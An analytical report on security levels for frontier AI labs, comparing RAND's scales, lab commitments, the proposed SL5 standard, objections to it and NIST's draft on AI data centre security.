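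On balance, a legal requirement looks worthwhile only if it is narrow. Requiring every lab to hold another general certificate would mostly produce documents. It would be much harder to satisfy a law with paperwork if each lab had to state who can access its model weights, and a team not chosen by the lab then tried to disprove that statement.

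## How much security an AI lab needs

An outside assessor can test whether a lab's defences work as the lab claims, but somebody still has to decide how strong they should be. Most people who discuss this use the scale that RAND published in 2024. Its lowest level, SL1, is meant to stop amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the highest level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable states. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, saying that a lab at that level "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by those states.

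### One scale for weights and another for insights

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added security levels for algorithmic insights. These build on the 2024 levels for model weights, partly because a thief who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. A lab could reasonably aim for different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

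The table shows what levels 3 to 5 add. It combines the two scales, and each level also includes the measures below it.

| Level | Code | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pinned versions, audits of dependencies, a separate environment for copying outside repositories | An insider-threat programme, screening of new hires | Temporary privileges, interfaces that let people use the weights without copying them |
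| 4 | Reproducible builds, an up-to-date list of components, SLSA Level 3 for all software | Travel rules, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure areas | Two people for the most sensitive insights, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Systems software that the lab can mathematically prove correct, very few permitted suppliers | Government clearance or an equivalent check, nobody in more than one top compartment | Isolated networks and sites, supervision of everyone who enters |

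The main technical change at level 4 is that the lab stops relying on ordinary software and hardware at the most critical points. At level 3, a program might limit how much data a server sends out each day, but an intruder who took over the server could raise the limit. At level 4, the hardware itself can't send data faster than the limit allows.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A state with an even chance of defeating any one layer would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent of the time and eight 0.4 percent of the time. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off all eight, a state only has to steal that account, much as the LiteLLM attacker stole the owner's token.

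Some measures seem to come too late in the scale. The experts rated software supply-chain compromise as feasible even for amateurs, yet version pinning first appears at level 3. A lab could therefore have every level 2 measure in place and still install a package version an attacker had uploaded that morning. Pinning takes little effort, so a lab should do it at level 1.

Other measures are much harder to adopt than they sound. Requiring SLSA Level 3 for all software would rule out many open-source packages, including the TanStack releases of May 2026, whose build platform reached only Level 2. A lab at SL4 would have to stop using such packages or rebuild them itself.

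### How the experts set the levels for insights

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more contributed written responses. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually. On worksheets, the experts answered yes or no to whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack, and whether defences could mitigate it. RAND combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then used the gaps between the attacker and defence scores to decide where a security level was too weak or too strict. In another chapter, RAND says the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5, so it is unclear which question they answered.

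A score built from yes-or-no answers measures how many experts agreed, not how easy an attack is. If all 20 experts thought a criminal gang could just barely manage an attack, that attack would get the top score. The sample is also small, so even if the experts had been chosen at random and 16 of the 20 said yes, the share among all such experts could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. These experts were not a random sample, and only one specialised in AI research, the work that the strictest measures would disrupt most.

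Nobody tested the levels by attacking labs that had reached them, so the study is weak evidence that level 4 would stop a particular intelligence agency. A lab can still use it to learn which defences experienced people would expect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their benchmarks are not a complete standard.

The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Those from conventional cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against a state. The former intelligence staff may know of attacks that the others have never seen, but they are used to employers who don't have to compete for customers.

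RAND's interviewees for the 2024 study disagreed even more deeply about the top two security levels for weights. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

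### Where the labs stand now

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the highest published estimate, which puts frontier labs at roughly SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI developers have probably already adopted the measures for levels 1 and 2 on the scale for insights, because those measures closely resemble normal good practice. They did not inspect any labs. The two estimates are compatible because they refer to different scales.

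The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier labs falls short of SL5. The task force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, includes decision-makers from AI labs, so it is probably well informed. It exists to promote SL5, but hardly anyone disputes this claim. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

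No lab appears to have published an outside assessment of its whole development environment, so there is little evidence on whether the labs are nearer to SL2 or SL4. The TanStack malware that reached OpenAI in May 2026 gives reason to doubt the higher estimates, at least for code, because it was not aimed at OpenAI and SL2 should stop most untargeted attacks. A lab at SL2 or above could still miss one such attack, but RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

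### What the labs have promised

Anthropic's original policy tied each level of model capability to a set of protections, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. It replaced this policy in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. GovAI cites a RAND security level as one measure this reasoning affects.

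*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the same day as the new policy, predicts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some people. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the earlier commitment was weaker than many readers had thought. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections also do not cover sophisticated insiders, so they commit the company to less than SL3 would.

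Google DeepMind refers to RAND's scale directly. Its February 2025 framework aimed for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's scales, criticised this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* because SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* partly addresses the criticism. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now uses Security Level 2+ as its standard for misuse risks, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. SL3 is meant to protect against the same attackers, but the name "2+" suggests that Google has not promised every SL3 measure. The company will also start assessing some risks before a model reaches a critical threshold,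 which should leave more time to build defences.

Nevo also complained that OpenAI didn't commit to concrete security measures in its 2025 framework, even for models that would make chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists more critical assets than RAND's 2024 scale covers, but outsiders can't tell from that list which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

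These documents also don't measure current security. A company may do more than it promises, as Google probably does, or miss a target it has published.

### The case for starting on level 5 now

Nevo and the SL5 Task Force want labs to begin preparing for level 5 before they need it. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The most capable states want frontier models and the know-how behind them.
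2. The labs' present defences would not stop a top-priority operation by such a state.
3. The buildings, chips and vetted staff that might stop one take years to prepare.
4. The loss would be grave.

The first premise is plausible, but there is less public evidence for it than one might expect. A judge acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, and the North Korean group that compromised Axios reached OpenAI along with many others who installed the package. But the best-run state operations would probably stay secret, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence against the premise.

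RAND supported the second premise in 2024, when it judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific gap in the chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection for data in use depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs of this kind don't try to resist physical attacks. Critics of Anthropic's arrangements with cloud companies had raised much the same concern about people who can handle the hardware.

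The third premise has the best support. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, so a lab that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation. Shielded buildings need special construction, and a lab can't vet hundreds of people in a week.

The fourth premise depends on what the stolen model can do. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned about a lab close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to develop its successors. The theft would therefore provide both the immediate usefulness of stolen weights and the lasting value of stolen insights. The SL5 Task Force expects that, without a special effort, labs will reach this stage before they reach SL5.

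Even if all four premises are true, labs should start now only if the defences also work and are worth their cost. Most of the objections concern these two assumptions.

### What the SL5 standard would require

Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of their standard in March 2026. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. If the slow items take three years, a lab that learns in January 2029 that it needs SL5 can be ready by July if it has prepared, but will otherwise be exposed until at least 2032.

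In the draft, the lab trains models and runs them internally on a network with no connection to the outside world. It keeps the weights of its most capable models in smaller areas of that network called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing connection would prevent a thief from sending out the weights even if every other defence failed. Only tested and signed code can run inside an enclave.

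Staff fall into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and staff in the top two tiers are also interviewed. The lab repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only people in the highest tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. A member of the highest tier must also take part in approving any operation on the weights.

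Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which makes it more likely that labs could follow it. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### Slower research, including safety research

Level 5 would slow most research on a lab's best models, and it might slow safety research the most. Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, as work that needs direct access to the weights. Interpretability researchers often run a small experiment, look at the result and change their code a few minutes later, but the standard forbids interactive coding inside an enclave. If testing and signing each change takes a day, a researcher who used to try 20 ideas a day can try only one. Outside evaluators would need constant escorts. As a result, a lab could fail to understand its model well enough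 to use it safely, even if the model were very hard to steal.

This objection is compatible with all four premises, since it disputes only whether the protection is worth its drawbacks. Nevo replies that labs should create the option of SL5 without necessarily using it, and that this does not in itself slow AI progress. That is a good reply about preparation, because a finished building with special shielding doesn't delay anyone's experiment. It does cost money, however, and Nevo expects full-scale facilities to need tens of billions of dollars.

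The reply doesn't help once the lab puts SL5 into effect. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the burden by limiting the enclaves to models above a capability threshold and allowing quicker experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. But safety researchers have the most reason to study the newest model, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only there. A lab preparing for SL5 should therefore also build tools that let researchers measure and alter a model's internal activity without being able to copy its weights. RAND similarly argues that better interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity.

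### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A lab could implement everything in the standard and still lose its best idea when a researcher mentions it over dinner or changes jobs. Rivals may also discover the same method independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret that halves the computing power needed may therefore give a lab a lead of only about eight months. On this view, level 5 would protect secrets that would leak or become obsolete anyway.

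The objection is to the assumption that the defences would work. It is a strong argument against level 5 for small insights, but a weak one for weights, because nobody can memorise terabytes. It also doesn't account for insights that are hard to remember in full. Some training systems run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a departing engineer who remembers the general idea may need months to rebuild the rest.

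Automated research might weaken the objection further. If models do most of the research inside an isolated network, fewer people will need to know each result, so fewer will be able to reveal it. This is speculative, and it would require staff to accept knowing less about their own lab's work. For now, the objection is a good reason to protect different assets at different levels. A lab can work towards level 5 for the weights of its most dangerous models while protecting most of its insights at level 2 or 3.

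### Rivals that do not follow

A lab that adopts level 5 alone may lose its lead to rivals that don't. It may not even keep a state from getting a similar model, because the state can steal one from a less secure company. This objection is close to Anthropic's reason for making some commitments depend on what others do. On this view, a theft would be grave, but one lab's defences would not do much to prevent the harm.

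Whether level 5 protects a lab's competitive lead depends partly on how large that lead is. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, and level 5 would slow its work by 20 percent. Over a year, the slowdown would take 2.4 months off its lead. If someone stole everything and gave it to the rival, the lab would lose all 12 months. On these invented figures, level 5 protects the lead only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. If the lab is only three months ahead, the reduction would have to be more than 80 points, which is far more than any defence is likely to achieve.

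A lab with a small lead therefore has little commercial reason to adopt level 5. But this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so Nevo doesn't expect the market to solve the problem. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in wartime, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Nevo wants the US government to fund the research, build prototype facilities and then lead the construction of full-scale ones. Shared facilities would reduce the disadvantage of going first, and requiring every leading lab to adopt level 5 would remove most of it within one country. Neither measure would bind foreign competitors, so the objection still partly holds for competition between countries.

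### Can a company vet its own staff?

A private company can't check an applicant against classified intelligence, so it has little chance of catching a planted candidate whose identity is genuine. An applicant who lies on a company's screening form may only lose the job, whereas lying on the government's clearance form is a crime. But government clearance is normally open only to US citizens, and many of the labs' researchers are foreign. These limits support the objection that a lab can't reach level 5 by itself, however early it starts.

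Thiergart and colleagues largely accept this. They describe their system as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, and list as an open question whether it is good enough. RAND also expects SL5 to require help from the national security community.

The usual reply is that the law can give private employers more help. Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. They require operators of nuclear power plants, many of them private companies, to screen people before giving them unescorted access, including through an FBI criminal records check. This screening mainly guards against sabotage, though, and a criminal records check is unlikely to expose a trained spy.

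Government vetting isn't reliable enough to depend on. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both held security clearances while they spied for Moscow for years. So a rule that nobody may handle model weights alone probably matters more than who does the vetting, and a lab can introduce it without waiting for a new law.

The objection is therefore a good reason to involve the government, but a poor reason to delay the other measures. A lab can ask chip makers for security features, find suitable sites and start checking the staff who work most closely with model weights while Congress decides what to do about clearances. It should also finish the measures for level 3, because an expensive isolated site is of little use if it runs code from an unpinned package.

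### What NIST's draft adds

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft notes that AI data centre security lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices. It recommends checking every request even if it comes from inside the network, logging access to data and models, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production. It also counts autonomous AI agents as insiders.

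Most of this will be familiar to a lab that already practises least privilege. The draft is more useful on threats below the operating system. Many servers contain a separate processor that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. An intruder who takes it over may be able to plant malicious code in the server's firmware. That code can survive a complete wipe of the disks, so wiping a GPU server between jobs would not remove it, though it protects well against ordinary malware.

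The draft also covers faults that could hide sabotage. Some defective chips occasionally return a wrong answer without reporting an error, and hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily or even hourly. If someone deliberately corrupted part of a training run, engineers might reasonably blame a bad chip. Neither of RAND's scales covers this, because both concern theft.

Guo and Tomlinson consider only the computing environment. They leave the building, staff, power and cooling systems, and supply-chain operations to separate work, and these include most of the items that make level 5 slow to reach. Their draft also doesn't sort its recommendations by class of attacker, so a lab can't use it to decide how much security is enough.

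FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds two gaps in existing standards that matter for the higher security levels. Monitoring methods that work in an ordinary company may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and standards outside classified settings rarely require enough protection against signals that leak from equipment. Until an AI-specific standard exists, FAI recommends adding requirements to a proven one. Thiergart and colleagues did this with NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

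Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard may be hard to reconcile with how labs want to train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how companies link several data centres to train one model, because a single site may not have enough power or cooling. They warn that attackers could target the links. Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to one building and don't yet know whether any long-distance link could withstand attack by a leading state. If none can, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, and training across several sites might become impractical. A lab would then have to give up either SL5 or any model that needs more power than one site can supply.

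NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, suggests that the result could influence US government purchasing requirements. The agenda for NIST's workshop on the subject (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3. If purchasing rules eventually required a particular security level, every lab that sells to the government would have to meet it, so none would be at a competitive disadvantage to the others for adopting it first.
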